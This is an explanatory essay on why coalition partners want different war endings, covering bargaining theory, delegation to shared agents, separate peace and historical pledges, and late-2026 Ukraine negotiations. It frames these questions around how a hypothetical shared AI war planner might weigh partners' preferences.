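# Coalition partners who want different endings to the same war, and how a shared AI planner could decide between them

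## What it means for a coalition to end a war

A coalition is two or more states fighting a common enemy in the same war, whether or not they have signed a treaty of alliance. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States formed one against Germany in the Second World War, and the United States and Israel formed one when they attacked Iran in 2026. Its members are called partners, and the lead partner is the one that supplies most of the force and usually the commander. Partners often disagree about when to stop fighting and on what terms. One government may want a ceasefire as soon as enemy troops have left its territory, while another wants to keep fighting until the enemy's government falls.

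Until now, governments have dealt with such disagreements through summits, councils and arguments among generals. In the future, they could share an AI planner, a single system that proposes or selects war plans for several partner governments. Its designers would have to decide what it does when those governments want different endings. Theories about how wars end and about agents who work for several masters both bear on that decision.

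### How a war between two states ends

Scholars long explained wars by what the winner stood to gain. *Paradigm Shift*, by the political scientists Lake and Wan (2025), describes how a different account took over from the mid-1990s and now fills widely used textbooks. Lake adopted this account early, so their history is sympathetic to it. The newer account treats war as a failure of bargaining. Fighting costs both sides lives and money, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the prize the fighting would eventually produce. Scholars then have to explain why the two sides sometimes cannot reach that agreement.

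A state keeps fighting while it expects to do better that way than by settling. Suppose two states are fighting over a river valley, and both expect that another year of war would leave the front about halfway along it. Each would accept a border at the halfway point today, and would give up a little more to avoid the fighting. Both would therefore prefer any border within some stretch around that point to another year of war. Now suppose each expects to take most of the valley. No border can give most of it to both, so they keep fighting.

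Lake and Wan list three obstacles to a bargain. First, a state knows more than its enemy about its own strength and resolve, and it has reason to exaggerate both, so the enemy discounts even its true statements. Second, a state that expects to grow stronger may be unable to convince its enemy that it will still respect the deal later. Third, some prizes, such as land with religious or national meaning, may be hard to divide, though many theorists doubt that this happens often, since one side can usually compensate the other with something else.

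Fighting can remove the first obstacle. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models two states that take turns proposing how to divide a benefit. When one rejects a proposal, they fight a battle over a single military objective, and then the state that rejected it makes a counter-offer. The war ends when a state accepts an offer, or when one side has lost every objective and the other takes the whole benefit. If both states know the odds of winning a battle, the state that receives the first offer accepts it and they never fight. If one is unsure of the odds, it learns about them during the war from battle results and from the enemy's offers and refusals. In the model, the offers and refusals are more informative, even though the enemy can manipulate them and cannot fake battle results.

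Slantchev concludes that fighting stops being useful once the two sides' expectations are so close that another battle would teach them little. They need only agree roughly on how likely the various results are, and neither has to believe it will lose. The terms also depend on who holds what at that moment, which is why armies often scramble for ground just before an armistice. The historian Strachan (2026), in *How Do Wars End?*, reaches a similar position without the mathematics. In his account, even unconditional surrender involves negotiation, because the loser hopes to save something that further fighting would take from it, and the winner expects to get more from a settlement than from continuing the war.

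Learning explains short wars better than long ones, because armies in daily contact should not need years to discover each other's strength. In *How Wars End*, Reiter (2010) adds another reason wars last, the fear that the enemy will break any settlement it signs. A government with that fear may refuse limited terms and hold out for total victory even when the odds are poor. Reiter tests this argument on more than twenty decisions and uses it to help explain why Britain would not seek terms from Germany after France fell in 1940.

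A more general doubt is whether governments act rationally in war. They judge a war by measures that may mislead them. The United States, for example, won most of its engagements in Vietnam and still lost the war. Leaders may also fight on because peace would remove them from office. Lake and Wan report that many bargaining theorists respond by modelling the leader's incentives instead of the country's. This preserves the theory but makes it harder to apply, because a leader's private stakes are much harder for an outsider to estimate than a country's.

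### Terms that several governments must accept

The partners in a coalition do not share a single view of what outcome is good enough to end the war. A partner's termination condition is the situation in which it is willing to stop fighting. The end state is the situation that should exist when operations finish, according to the war plan. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) treats the end state as a political statement of "an acceptable concluding situation". For NATO, this statement would normally come from the North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat, and it should exist well before any forces move. It may also be tied to a mandate, which is the agreed text, often a UN Security Council resolution, that sets out what the partners may use force for.

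An end state is part of a plan, while a termination condition is the point at which a particular government would stop fighting. Several governments can therefore agree to the same end state, particularly if it is loosely worded, and still have different termination conditions.

What a partner will accept depends on its walk-away payoff, which is what it expects to get if it leaves the common effort or the coalition breaks up. One partner might go home with little harm done, while another would face the enemy alone. A partner can also leave by making a separate peace, an armistice or treaty with the enemy that does not include the others. The enemy can deliberately raise one partner's walk-away payoff by encouraging such a peace. Strachan observes that a side that does this usually wants to divide its enemies on the way to a fuller victory.

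A partner's acceptable set contains every outcome that it values at least as much as its walk-away payoff. The common set contains the outcomes acceptable to every partner. An outcome may be a peace treaty, or it may be another season of joint operations and whatever ending the partners expect from it.

In the river valley example, suppose two allied states are fighting their way up from the lower end. One has lost towns near the top and would rather fight on alone than accept a border below them. Its partner has come from far away, wants only to reopen the road through the lower valley, and could go home at any time. The distant partner would be content with a border near the top but dislikes the fighting needed to get there. If it would still rather fight for that border than go home, the common set contains the borders near the top. Otherwise, the common set is empty, and the coalition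 is in trouble whatever the enemy does.

Even if the coalition partners would all accept some of the same outcomes, the war ends only if the enemy also prefers one of those outcomes to fighting on. Tuck, in *Theoretical Perspectives on the Ending of Wars*, calls the range of agreements a belligerent would accept its "bargaining space", and expects peace when the two sides' spaces overlap. He adds that a belligerent that depends on others may also need their consent. Italy tried to surrender to the Allies in 1943, but its partner Germany would not allow it and largely defeated the attempt.

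If nothing else changes, each additional partner can only remove outcomes from the common set. But a new partner's troops usually worsen the enemy's prospects, which may widen what the enemy will concede. The opposite happens when partners prepare to leave. Between 2012 and 2014, the coalition in Afghanistan planned to withdraw most of its forces by the end of 2014 and had good reason to want a settlement first. As Tuck points out, the Taliban expected to be stronger after the withdrawal and had little reason to negotiate before it. The common set can also shift in the middle of a campaign because membership changes. According to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Multinational Operations* (2019), commanders should expect partners to enter and leave as their national objectives change.

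### One instruction or several

A general who commands a coalition's forces acts for the partner governments, and so would a shared AI planner. Each government is a principal, meaning a party that an agent acts for. *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (Tierney 2008) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority to make a decision or take an action. The principal must be able, at least in principle, to take the authority back. If it cannot, Tierney calls the arrangement abdication.

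Governments that share an agent form a collective principal if they first agree on one instruction and then give it to the agent. They are multiple principals if each instructs the agent separately, without needing the others' consent.

Tierney's example of a collective principal is the UN Security Council, which sent weapons inspectors to Iraq. In late 2002 and early 2003, the US government badly wanted the inspectors to report that Iraq was in material breach of its obligations, but it could do very little to make that happen. The inspectors answered to the Council as a body, and a new instruction needed nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. A member of such a group can quit, but it cannot dismiss or redirect the agent by itself. A coalition partner's protection against an agent it no longer trusts therefore depends on how well it would do by leaving.

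*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models principals who do not coordinate. Each principal offers the agent a schedule of payments that depends on results, and the agent responds only to the sum of the offers, so any principal can cancel what the others have offered and add its own. The agent's chosen action is still achieved at the lowest total cost to the principals, but it may not be the action they would have picked together. Bernheim and Whinston find that this extra loss generally appears when the agent's hidden behaviour would have hurt the principals even if they had cooperated. Governments influence a coalition commander with troops, permissions and promotions more than with fees, so the result carries over only loosely, but it suggests that separate instructions do the most damage when nobody can see well what the agent is doing.

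Coalition commanders have always worked under something between these two arrangements, because governments that agree on a joint instruction still keep control of their own soldiers. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nations rarely if ever give up national command, and forces in a multinational operation always have at least two chains of command, one national and one multinational. Governments also attach caveats to the troops they send, which can restrict where those troops serve or the type of operation they join, according to War on the Rocks. Commanders learn of some of these caveats only informally. Auerswald and Saideman drew on more than 250 interviews for *NATO in Afghanistan* and found that some countries deferred to their officers in the field while others held them strictly accountable.

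The best-documented case is General Wesley Clark, who led NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999. As NATO's supreme commander in Europe, he answered to the North Atlantic Council. He also commanded US forces in Europe, and in that role he answered to the US Secretary of Defense and the President. *How to Kill a Military Career* (Auerswald, Saideman and Tierney, 2006) calls this arrangement a hybrid principal, in which a collective body and one of its member governments each have authority over the same agent. The United States could negotiate and accept a compromise in the Council, then use its direct authority over Clark to override it.

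The Council's instructions did not fully reflect what its members wanted. NATO takes no votes, and a proposal passes if no government objects strongly enough to block it. Greece opposed the war but kept quiet in the Council and gave logistical support.

Auerswald and colleagues expected an agent in Clark's position to follow Washington, because it controlled his career and watched him most closely. His conduct before the war doesn't fit that prediction well. On Bosnia he sided with NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, against a more cautious Pentagon, and he reportedly told officers to be more aggressive while keeping the strategy off paper. The Pentagon then gradually tightened its oversight, and after the war it brought him home early and forced him to retire. One case cannot settle a theory, as the three researchers say, but this one shows an agent using a disagreement between two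 principals to pursue a policy he favoured.

Principals exploit the gap too. In 2009, according to War on the Rocks, Admiral James Stavridis, who held the same two posts, was told not to give NATO's secretary general a copy of the US field commander's assessment of the war in Afghanistan. The White House wanted to be comfortable with the contents before NATO discussed them.

### From drafting options to recommending a halt

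A shared planner could be used at very different points in this structure, which can be distinguished by the planning stages in NATO doctrine. Staffs develop several courses of action, test them (often by wargaming), and compare them. The commander chooses one, and the staff turns it into a full plan that includes criteria for termination. Once operations begin, commanders keep checking whether the original end state and those criteria are still valid and attainable.

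| What the system does | What people still do |
|---|---|
| Drafts courses of action | Test, compare and choose among them; write their own |
| Tests the options and ranks them | Choose, with the ranking as advice |
| Chooses operations | Set the end state; overrule or withdraw the system |
| Chooses operations and recommends when to stop | Accept or reject the recommendation; overrule or withdraw the system |

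At the top of the table, a planner is software that drafts options for human staffs, who can reject any of them. It still has some influence, because a staff short of time may never consider an option that the software leaves out. At the bottom, the planner is a system that governments might in future trust to select operations and rely on for advice about when to stop. That role would extend into decisions that NATO's doctrine leaves to political authorities, because advice to stop implies that the result is good enough, and the partners may disagree about whether it is.

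How the governments give their instructions matters as much as the level of delegation. If they negotiate one end state and give it to the planner as a collective principal, they have made the hard compromises themselves, and the planner looks for ways to carry them out. If each government enters its own demands, the planner has to make the compromises that diplomats used to make, and it needs an aggregation rule, a formula or procedure that turns several partners' preferences into one choice. Clark's history suggests that governments would try to do both, agreeing on a text in public while keeping a private channel to the planner.

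Such a planner would face three tasks that are easy to confuse. One is to find the outcomes that all partners accept. This mostly requires estimating what each government values, what it expects from further fighting and what it would get by leaving. The planner can get any of these wrong, and governments can lie about them.

Choosing among the outcomes in the common set is a different kind of problem, because better intelligence can't resolve it. In the valley, both allies might accept either of two borders, with one preferring the higher line and the other the lower. Somebody has to decide how much each ally's preference counts. A planner that picks one line has applied such a weighting, even if its designers never wrote one down.

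The last question is what the planner should do when the common set is empty. It could report this and stop, leaving the governments to renegotiate or part ways. It could continue with the last agreed plan, which favours whichever partner wants to keep fighting. Or it could choose the outcome that most partners prefer, or that the lead partner prefers, and so impose on at least one government something worse than leaving. That government could respond by withdrawing its forces, unless it has put them under the system's direction and cannot easily get them back. In that case it has, in Tierney's terms, come close to abdicating.

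## Why partners on one side want different endings

Partners who share an enemy can still want different conditions for ending the war because of six differences between them: what each has at stake, how much of the war's burden each bears, whether they expect to be rivals afterwards, how close each is to the enemy's territory, what political deadlines each government faces, and what each expects from further fighting.

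A partner that could lose its territory or its government has more at stake than one that has come to help. The United States could end its expensive commitment in Afghanistan, but the Afghan government was fighting for survival. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban at Doha to withdraw. The Afghan government, which US troops had protected for almost two decades, was not a party to the agreement, and the Taliban overthrew that government in August 2021.

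Even partners with similar stakes argue about who should bear the losses. In *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, the political scientist Scott Wolford gives the example of Britain and France, which clashed over how to divide effort, territory and casualties on the Western Front in the First World War. Heavy losses can make a government want to stop sooner, or make it feel that only a better settlement would justify them.

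Partners who expect to become rivals also worry about each other's gains. The coalition that won the Second World War broke up soon after its victory, and Wolford traces the later wars in divided Korea and Vietnam to the rivalries that followed. A government that foresees such a rivalry may want to keep fighting until its own troops hold more ground, or to end the war before its ally's troops take more.

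Distance from the enemy affects which terms a partner can accept. In November 2026, US envoys pressed for a deal on Ukraine that would also cover NATO's rules and where troops and weapons could be placed in Europe, according to Vlasti.net's *Вашингтон пропонував Києву залишити Донбас в обмін на членство в НАТО* (2026), a Ukrainian-language summary of a Bloomberg report. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, objected that NATO's eastern flank was not a bargaining chip. Lithuania borders Russian territory, so it would have to live beside whatever forces such a deal allowed there. But a nearby partner does not always want a longer war, because it also takes more of the damage while the fighting lasts.

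Elections give leaders deadlines unrelated to the fighting. The Republicans lost the US midterm elections in November 2026, and Congress changes hands in January. The Trump administration urged Ukraine to settle by then because it feared that the new Congress would increase support for Ukraine, according to UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026). *Trump Envoys Tell Moscow Time Is Running Out for Ukraine Peace Deal*, from the Ukrainian government-backed UNITED24 Media, reports that US envoys also warned Moscow that a tougher Congress could send Ukraine more aid, so the current talks might be Russia's best chance. If the envoys are right about Congress, the prospect of more aid gives Ukraine a reason to wait, even as it gives Russia a reason to settle quickly.

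Finally, partners who want the same settlement may disagree about whether more fighting would bring it closer. In Berlin on 19 November 2026, the leaders of Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine said that Russia had suffered record losses that year without taking a single strategically important town, and that it could not outlast Ukraine and its supporters (Bundesregierung, *Joint Statement*, 2026). On that forecast, continued pressure should improve the terms. But Jared Kushner, one of the two US envoys, has relayed Russia's assurance that it wants a "permanent peace" (Vivdych, *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow*, 2026), which would favour an early deal.

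Governments are also divided internally. Senators of both parties pushed back when Kushner briefed them on 1 December. The Wall Street Journal reported that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, does not think Russia is serious about negotiating (cited in Fenbert 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). Public forecasts may also differ from private ones, because states have reason to exaggerate their strength.

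### The price of a partner

Wolford's theory explains why states with different interests fight together. A state that joins someone else's war spends money, loses lives, and neglects other priorities, so it asks for something in return. The lead partner may pay it directly, give it influence over the spoils, promise it a share of reparations, or compromise on how to fight and what to demand from the enemy.

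A compromise over demands changes how the war can end. In the river valley, the state that has lost its towns might like to push past them into enemy land, but it could win its distant ally's help by promising to stop once it has the towns back.

In Wolford's model, a state building a coalition favors partners whose preferences resemble its own, but it accepts larger differences when a candidate would do more to improve its chances of winning. A state that badly needs help may therefore end up with allies who want something quite different. Wolford uses the model to explain why negotiations between the United States and Turkey over war with Iraq succeeded in 1991 and failed in 2003.

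Keeping a partner can also weaken a coalition's threats. Suppose the lead partner is willing to fight a very destructive war and its ally is not. To convince the enemy, the lead partner would have to show that it is ready for such a war, which might drive the ally away. If the enemy is relatively weak, the lead partner may hide its willingness to fight so that the ally stays. The enemy then underestimates the danger and is more likely to refuse the coalition's demands. The ally's caution can thus make a war less destructive but more likely. Against a strong enemy, the ally's caution can help keep the peace, because it discourages the lead partner from bluffing when it is unwilling to fight.

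Wolford tests his theory on a new dataset of international crises, which are periods of tension when war is possible but not inevitable. States count as a coalition if they threaten or use force together. Crises involving coalitions escalate to war and draw in other states more often than crises involving states acting alone, and the coalitions' greater military power does not fully explain this. Wolford also finds that victorious coalitions cooperated for longer when their members had similar foreign-policy preferences.

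These tests do not measure when a partner stops fighting. The finding about victorious coalitions comes closest, but it concerns partners who have beaten their common enemy and so have lost a strong reason to stay together. A diverse coalition can fight together until victory and break up soon afterward, as the victors of 1945 did.

### How a supporter and its partner drift apart

*Why can't the United States end allies' wars?* (2026), a study from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives more direct evidence about disagreements during a war. Dafna Rand, a former US assistant secretary of state, and her team ask why the United States has so little influence over when its partners stop fighting, even though it often spends tens of billions of dollars on their wars.

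They interviewed more than 30 senior officials from the National Security Council, the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. These officials had taken part in decisions about four wars:

- Afghanistan in the period before the Doha agreement
- the Saudi-led coalition's campaign in Yemen from 2015
- Ukraine's defence against the Russian invasion of 2022
- Israel's war in Gaza after the attacks of 7 October 2023

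The team asked the same questions about each war so that it could compare the answers. It also held group discussions, read hundreds of public documents and asked foreign officials how they had understood American messages. Afghanistan was a special case because the United States had invaded the country and created the government it was supporting. The July report therefore focuses on Ukraine and Gaza and uses the other two wars to illustrate broader trends.

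In all four wars, the United States and its partner began without a clear end state, and their early conversations were vague about what would count as victory and what would happen on the "day after". Many officials, perhaps most, regretted this because it complicated later diplomacy. Both governments would have welcomed total victory, so at the start they had little reason to argue about what they would accept short of it.

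American officials at first agreed closely with their counterparts on strategy and operations, but the two sides moved apart as the wars went on, and the United States did not command the forces doing the fighting. Public and congressional support started high and then declined, faster when people objected to how the partner was fighting. US officials came to see a negotiated settlement as the best way to secure American interests, while the partner usually remained much more committed to continuing the war, almost regardless of the consequences.

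The study also finds that US leverage over a partner tended to fall after the early stages of a war. This is somewhat surprising, because falling support at home should make a threat to cut off aid more believable. It may be partly because a partner determined to fight on will tolerate a great deal of pressure. Rand's team also observes that partners can dismiss inconsistent messages from US agencies or play the agencies off against each other. Brookings recommends that the United States agree on the end state with a partner at the outset, make its assistance conditional on that agreement, and hold its own talks with the enemy.

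The evidence for that advice rests heavily on the recollections of US officials, and interviewees sometimes gave different accounts of the same meeting. Officials who regret a missed opportunity may overestimate how much influence they had. Saudi, Ukrainian and Israeli leaders might explain the same disagreements differently. The United States found all four wars hard to end, so they cannot show how often a supporter and its partner agree easily.

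The United States, moreover, was not the main combatant in Yemen, Ukraine or Gaza. A government whose soldiers are dying may want to stop even sooner, but it also has more control over the fighting than one that only supplies weapons. Rand has since argued in *Why Are Wars Increasingly Difficult to End?* (Rand, Rose and colleagues, 2026) that wars the United States starts, such as the one with Iran, are also failing to end definitively.

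### Ukraine and its supporters in late 2026

Ukraine and the countries that back it face many of the same disagreements as states that fight together, because Ukraine depends on its supporters and they can reduce their help. They are not a coalition in the strict sense, since the supporters send weapons and money but do not fight. More than 30 of the supporters do belong to a group called the Coalition of the Willing, which France, Germany and Britain lead.

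Russian, Ukrainian and US officials met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026, in their first three-way talks for nine months. *Day one in Abu Dhabi* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Russia still demanded the rest of Donetsk Oblast, a province in the eastern Donbas region, which Ukraine still found unacceptable. The Russian delegation wanted to discuss Europe's security order rather than a ceasefire. The talks ended without a breakthrough.

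Ukraine's government is willing to accept an immediate ceasefire, but it has conditions for what comes afterwards. *Zelensky says U.S. raised territory-for-NATO trade-off* (Percival, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky has said Ukraine will not recognise occupied land as Russian or commit to neutrality, which would require a change to its constitution. Zelensky also wants security guarantees from NATO and the European Union, weapons and funding for the army, and money for reconstruction. He says he would have to put any formal proposal to the Ukrainian public.

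The US government's position on NATO membership for Ukraine has changed. In August 2025, President Trump ruled out membership, refused to send US troops to protect Ukraine, and suggested that European countries take the lead in its defence. In November 2026, American negotiators asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from the parts of Donbas it still holds if it joined NATO. Zelensky disclosed the question, and The Jerusalem Post's *Jared Kushner floats Ukraine NATO membership if Kyiv cedes Donbas to Russia* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Kushner had raised the idea at a military airfield in Dublin. It was not a concrete offer, and Rubio had pointed out in October that every NATO member would have to agree. Rubio also said that the administration was simply focused on ending the conflict. The administration probably cares more about getting an agreement than about whether Ukraine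 joins NATO, since it reversed its view on membership in little more than a year.

The European leaders set out their requirements in Berlin on 19 November. They want the fighting to stop first and Ukraine then to receive legally binding security guarantees, which could include a European-led multinational force with US support. They reject changing borders by force and insist that Ukraine remain free to choose its alliances. Russian state assets would stay frozen until Russia ended the war and paid compensation. As first steps, the leaders proposed a halt to attacks on energy supplies over the winter and a ceasefire to protect food exports through the Black Sea.

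They also refused to make agreements on wider European security while the war continued, whereas the US envoys wanted to negotiate wider security and an end to the war together. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and Kushner were still arguing about this on 23 November, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen and Kushner clash over peace talks sequence* (2026). The order matters because Russia could use the continuing war to extract concessions that would affect all of Europe. Trump had met Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping in China hours before the Berlin meeting, which added to Europeans' fears of a deal made without them. Euronews' *Europe rejects 'Yalta 2.0' for Ukraine after Trump meets Putin and Xi* (2026) reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, warned against a "Yalta format", a reference to the 1945 conference at which three great powers made decisions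 about the rest of Europe.

Ukraine does not fit the Brookings pattern neatly. It is doing the fighting but would stop at once, and it disagrees with the US government mainly about terms. The terms each would accept might still overlap. Zelensky has not ruled out withdrawing from Donbas in return for NATO membership and the rest of the package, provided Ukraine keeps its legal claim to the land. But the US government cannot grant membership by itself, and Putin has long called Ukrainian membership a red line.

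On 4 December, officials from Ukraine, the European Union, NATO and five European countries met the US envoys online. Afterwards they issued a statement declaring themselves "fully aligned" (Prime Minister's Office, *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation*, 2026). The United States did not join in issuing it. The statement does not mention Donbas or Ukrainian membership of NATO, and it calls for talks on "all relevant questions" without setting their order. As of 5 December, Russia had not agreed to a date for the next round.

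Disagreements like these do not usually break up a coalition. In the political scientist Alex Weisiger's figures on abandonment, most partners stay in a war to the end. Ukraine's European supporters have also kept paying. NATO members have pledged €70 billion in military aid for 2026 and at least as much for 2027, and the European Union is lending Ukraine €90 billion through 2027.

Some partners join negotiations they dislike because their other options look worse to them. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Europe fears Trump-Putin deal on Ukraine could undermine Coalition of the Willing* (2026) reports concerns that a deal between Trump and Putin could make the coalition irrelevant. According to Vlasti.net, many EU leaders concluded in mid-November that they had to join the negotiations, although they disliked bargaining over European security. If they stayed away, others might agree to concessions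 that Europe could not accept, or Trump might abandon the talks.

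## Leaving the war, and pledges not to

A partner that dislikes where a war is heading can leave it, either by bringing its troops home or by signing a separate peace. Even if nobody leaves, the option limits what the coalition can do, because it has to offer any member it wants to keep at least as good an outcome as that member would get by leaving. A planner choosing for the whole coalition would face the same limit.

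### How an enemy buys out one partner

The enemy usually starts the process by offering one member of the coalition better terms than that member could expect later in the war. It can gain from a generous offer because ending the fight with one opponent frees troops to fight the rest. In the river valley, the enemy could offer the distant ally free use of the lower road in return for going home. The road is worth little to the enemy, and the state that lost its towns would then have to fight for them alone.

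A member that accepts the offer saves the lives and money that further fighting would take, and it no longer risks losing the war. But it gives up its influence over the final settlement, and the remaining partners may divide territory and reparations without it. It may also have to face the enemy alone if the enemy breaks the deal, since the allies it deserted have little reason to help it. That danger is greatest for a state that borders the enemy. A member that thinks one of its partners is about to leave also has a reason to go first, while the enemy still gains enough from an exit to offer good terms.

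Once a member has left, the others must either settle as well or take over its share of the war. The Allies tried to put Germany in this position in the Second World War. In June 1943 Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, wrote to Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, that he hoped to knock Italy out of the war that year. Germany would then have to replace 32 Italian divisions in the Balkans and hold a new front in northern Italy, which would draw German troops away from the Soviet Union. In a letter three months earlier, Churchill had suggested that Stalin ask the Americans what terms Finland, which was also fighting beside Germany, would accept. Both letters appear in an official Soviet edition, *Correspondence between the Chairman of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (Stalin and Churchill, online 2010).

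Political scientists call such efforts wedge strategies. Churchill hoped that one exit would lead to others. At Tehran in November 1943, he told Stalin and the US president, Franklin Roosevelt, that Romania had already put out peace feelers, according to the *Bohlen Minutes*, the American interpreter's record of the opening session. He thought Germany's smaller partners might desert it in a landslide if Turkey joined the Allies.

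### How France ended Britain's war in 1856

A partner can end a coalition's war without signing a separate agreement, as France did in the Crimean War. Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire fought Russia together from 1854, and the Italian kingdom of Sardinia joined them in 1855. Britain and France had promised at the start to consult each other before making any arrangement with Russia. In September 1855, after a siege of nearly a year, they took Sevastopol, the home of Russia's Black Sea fleet.

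The two governments drew opposite conclusions from this success. French soldiers had captured the decisive fort while a British assault nearby failed, so Emperor Napoleon III had a victory to show his war-weary public. Lord Palmerston, the British prime minister, thought Britain was only now ready to fight properly. Its army had recovered from a terrible first winter, its shipyards were building vessels to attack Russian bases in the Baltic, and Palmerston wanted to push Russia back much further. Napoleon replied that another campaign would need grander aims, such as restoring Poland, but Britain did not want to fight for those aims.

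In November, French and Austrian diplomats drafted terms while Russian intermediaries privately sounded out the French government. Britain obtained some changes, but it could not reject the terms altogether without risking having to fight on without the French army, by far the largest allied force in the Crimea. Austria, which had stayed neutral, presented the terms to Russia in December as an ultimatum. Russia accepted them in January 1856, and the powers signed the Treaty of Paris on 30 March. Russia lost the right to keep a navy on the Black Sea and gave up land near the mouth of the Danube, which was much less than Palmerston had hoped for.

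Russia was short of money and Austria might have joined its enemies, so French impatience may not explain the whole peace. But it does explain why Britain accepted it. Palmerston's government thought the terms looked better than another year of war with only the Ottomans and Sardinians as allies. France had kept its promise to consult Britain, which let Britain state its case and win a few amendments but gave it no way to keep French troops in the field.

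### Which partners leave

*Exiting the Coalition* (2016), by Alex Weisiger, examines when states abandon their partners during a war, whereas prominent arguments about how alliances break up concentrate on peacetime. Weisiger argues that battlefield events strongly influence which states leave. In his account, states fighting independently of their partners are more likely to defect because they are attractive targets for a wedge strategy, in which the enemy tries to split the coalition.

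A separate front might matter because a state that has one can stop fighting without separating its troops from its allies', and its exit frees every enemy soldier who was facing it. An army in the middle of a shared line would have more trouble leaving, since its allies would probably notice the preparations and would have troops next to it when it stopped.

But coalitions do not assign fronts at random. Governments that trust each other and want similar things may be more willing to mix their armies, and they would probably stay together anyway. Geography also matters, because a state that shares a long border with the enemy often has to fight there whether or not its allies can reach it. Moving a doubtful partner's troops into the common line might therefore do less to keep it in the war than Weisiger's argument suggests.

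Setbacks and changes of government can also make a country more likely to leave a war. Mounting losses make victory look less likely and more expensive, so a government becomes more open to an offer it would once have refused. A new leader often has less to lose by ending a war that someone else started. Spain is a recent example, although its troops belonged to an occupation force and were not fighting another state's army. As Mello recounts in *Paths towards Coalition Defection*, José Zapatero had just become prime minister after campaigning against the war when he announced the immediate withdrawal of Spain's troops from Iraq in April 2004.

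When one partner leaves, those who remain have more fighting to do and less chance of winning. That could cause further exits, but partners may also leave at about the same time because they all received the same bad news. In the autumn of 1918, Bulgaria, the Ottoman Empire and Austria-Hungary all signed armistices within about five weeks of one another. Each exit exposed Germany's remaining partners to attack, but Germany was also visibly losing in France. It is hard to say how much the later exits were due to the earlier ones and how much to Germany's losses.

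### Promises to stay

Governments have often promised their allies not to leave a war on their own. Britain, France and Russia did so in London on 5 September 1914, a month into the First World War, when German armies were close to Paris. In a two-sentence text, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Declaration between the United Kingdom, France, and Russia* (1915), they undertook not to conclude peace separately during the war. They also agreed that, when peace terms came to be discussed, none of them would demand conditions without the previous agreement of each of the others.

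The second promise went further than the first, which a government could keep by waiting until its allies were ready to talk and then making whatever demands it liked. The second also required its allies' consent to those demands, which in principle gave each of the three governments a veto over what the others could ask for.

The Allies also wanted the enemy to hear this promise. A report from London two days later, reproduced in Papers Past's *Allies' Declaration*, welcomed it as ending the German press's idea that Germany could punish France sufficiently and then offer it very acceptable terms. The Spectator, a British weekly, thought it unthinkable that any of the three would desert, but still welcomed a signed pledge because it put the matter beyond doubt and would frustrate German intrigue. An enemy that believes no ally will make a separate peace has less reason to offer one, so a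 pledge may help even before any ally's loyalty is tested. Japan joined the declaration in October 1915, and the UK Treaty Series also contains a new version with Italy as a fifth member.

Russia broke the pledge. The tsar's government had turned down German approaches earlier in the war, but revolution removed the tsar in March 1917, and the Bolsheviks seized power in November. They regarded the war as their predecessors' crime and agreed to an armistice in December. In March 1918, at Brest-Litovsk, they signed a peace that gave up enormous territories in the west, including Ukraine. Russia had been fighting on a front of its own, which fits Weisiger's argument, but it had also suffered terrible losses and changed leaders.

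The Bolsheviks accepted very bad terms from Germany because they had no army that could resist and a revolution to save at home. A collapsing coalition partner will settle for much less than an enemy might have to offer a healthy one. Whatever the terms, Russia's exit hurt France and Britain, because Germany moved troops west for a great offensive that spring.

The Allies in the Second World War made a broader promise. On 1 January 1942, 26 governments signed the *Declaration by United Nations* (U.S. Statutes at Large, 1942), each pledging not to make a separate armistice or peace with the enemies. The 1914 declaration had mentioned only peace, but an armistice can take an army out of a war months before a treaty does. The signatories also declared that complete victory was essential, and each promised to use its full resources against the enemies with which it was at war. Limiting the promise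 to those enemies allowed the Soviet Union to sign without having to fight Japan.

The 1942 text has no equivalent of the earlier promise to agree on demands. "Complete victory" named an ending that all 26 governments could accept, but it did not settle what they would do with a defeated Germany, who would occupy it, or how much fighting each would do.

It is hard to tell whether such pledges keep partners in a war. Governments have most reason to ask for one when they already fear that a partner will leave, so the coalitions that sign pledges may be the ones most likely to lose members. Pledges could therefore keep some partners in the war even if coalitions with them lost as many members as coalitions without them.

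### Stalin asks for a second front

The longest argument among the Allies of the Second World War was about something their pledges did not cover. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Within three weeks, Stalin had proposed an Anglo-Soviet declaration, and Churchill had told him that Britain was wholly in favour. Under the declaration, neither country would make a separate peace, and each would help the other "without any precision as to quantity or quality".

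On 18 July Stalin asked more precisely for a front in northern France and another in the Arctic. He thought the best moment was now, while Hitler's forces were busy in the east. Churchill replied, in the Stalin and Churchill letters, that his military chiefs saw no way to act in France on a useful scale. The Germans had 40 divisions there and had spent more than a year fortifying the coast. A landing would end in "a bloody repulse" before Germany had to move a single unit from the Soviet front. He offered raids on shipping in the far north and, later, several hundred fighter aircraft.

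By 3 September, the Soviet Union had lost more than half of Ukraine, and German troops were just outside Leningrad. Stalin wrote that the Germans considered the threat in the west a bluff, so they were moving troops east with impunity and planned to beat their enemies one at a time. He asked for a landing that year in France or the Balkans to draw off 30 to 40 German divisions, and for 400 aircraft and 500 tanks a month. Without both, he warned, the Soviet Union would either be defeated or be too weak to help its allies for a long time.

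Stalin did not threaten to make peace, and the declaration against a separate peace was less than two months old. But Churchill told Roosevelt that month that he could not dismiss the impression that the Soviet government might be considering separate terms, although nothing its ambassador had said justified that conclusion.

### What the Allies promised in 1942

Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, took the request to London and Washington in the spring of 1942. The interpreter, Cross, took notes of Molotov's meeting with Roosevelt on 30 May. His *Memorandum of Conference Held at the White House* shows how a hope became something the Soviet government could treat as a commitment.

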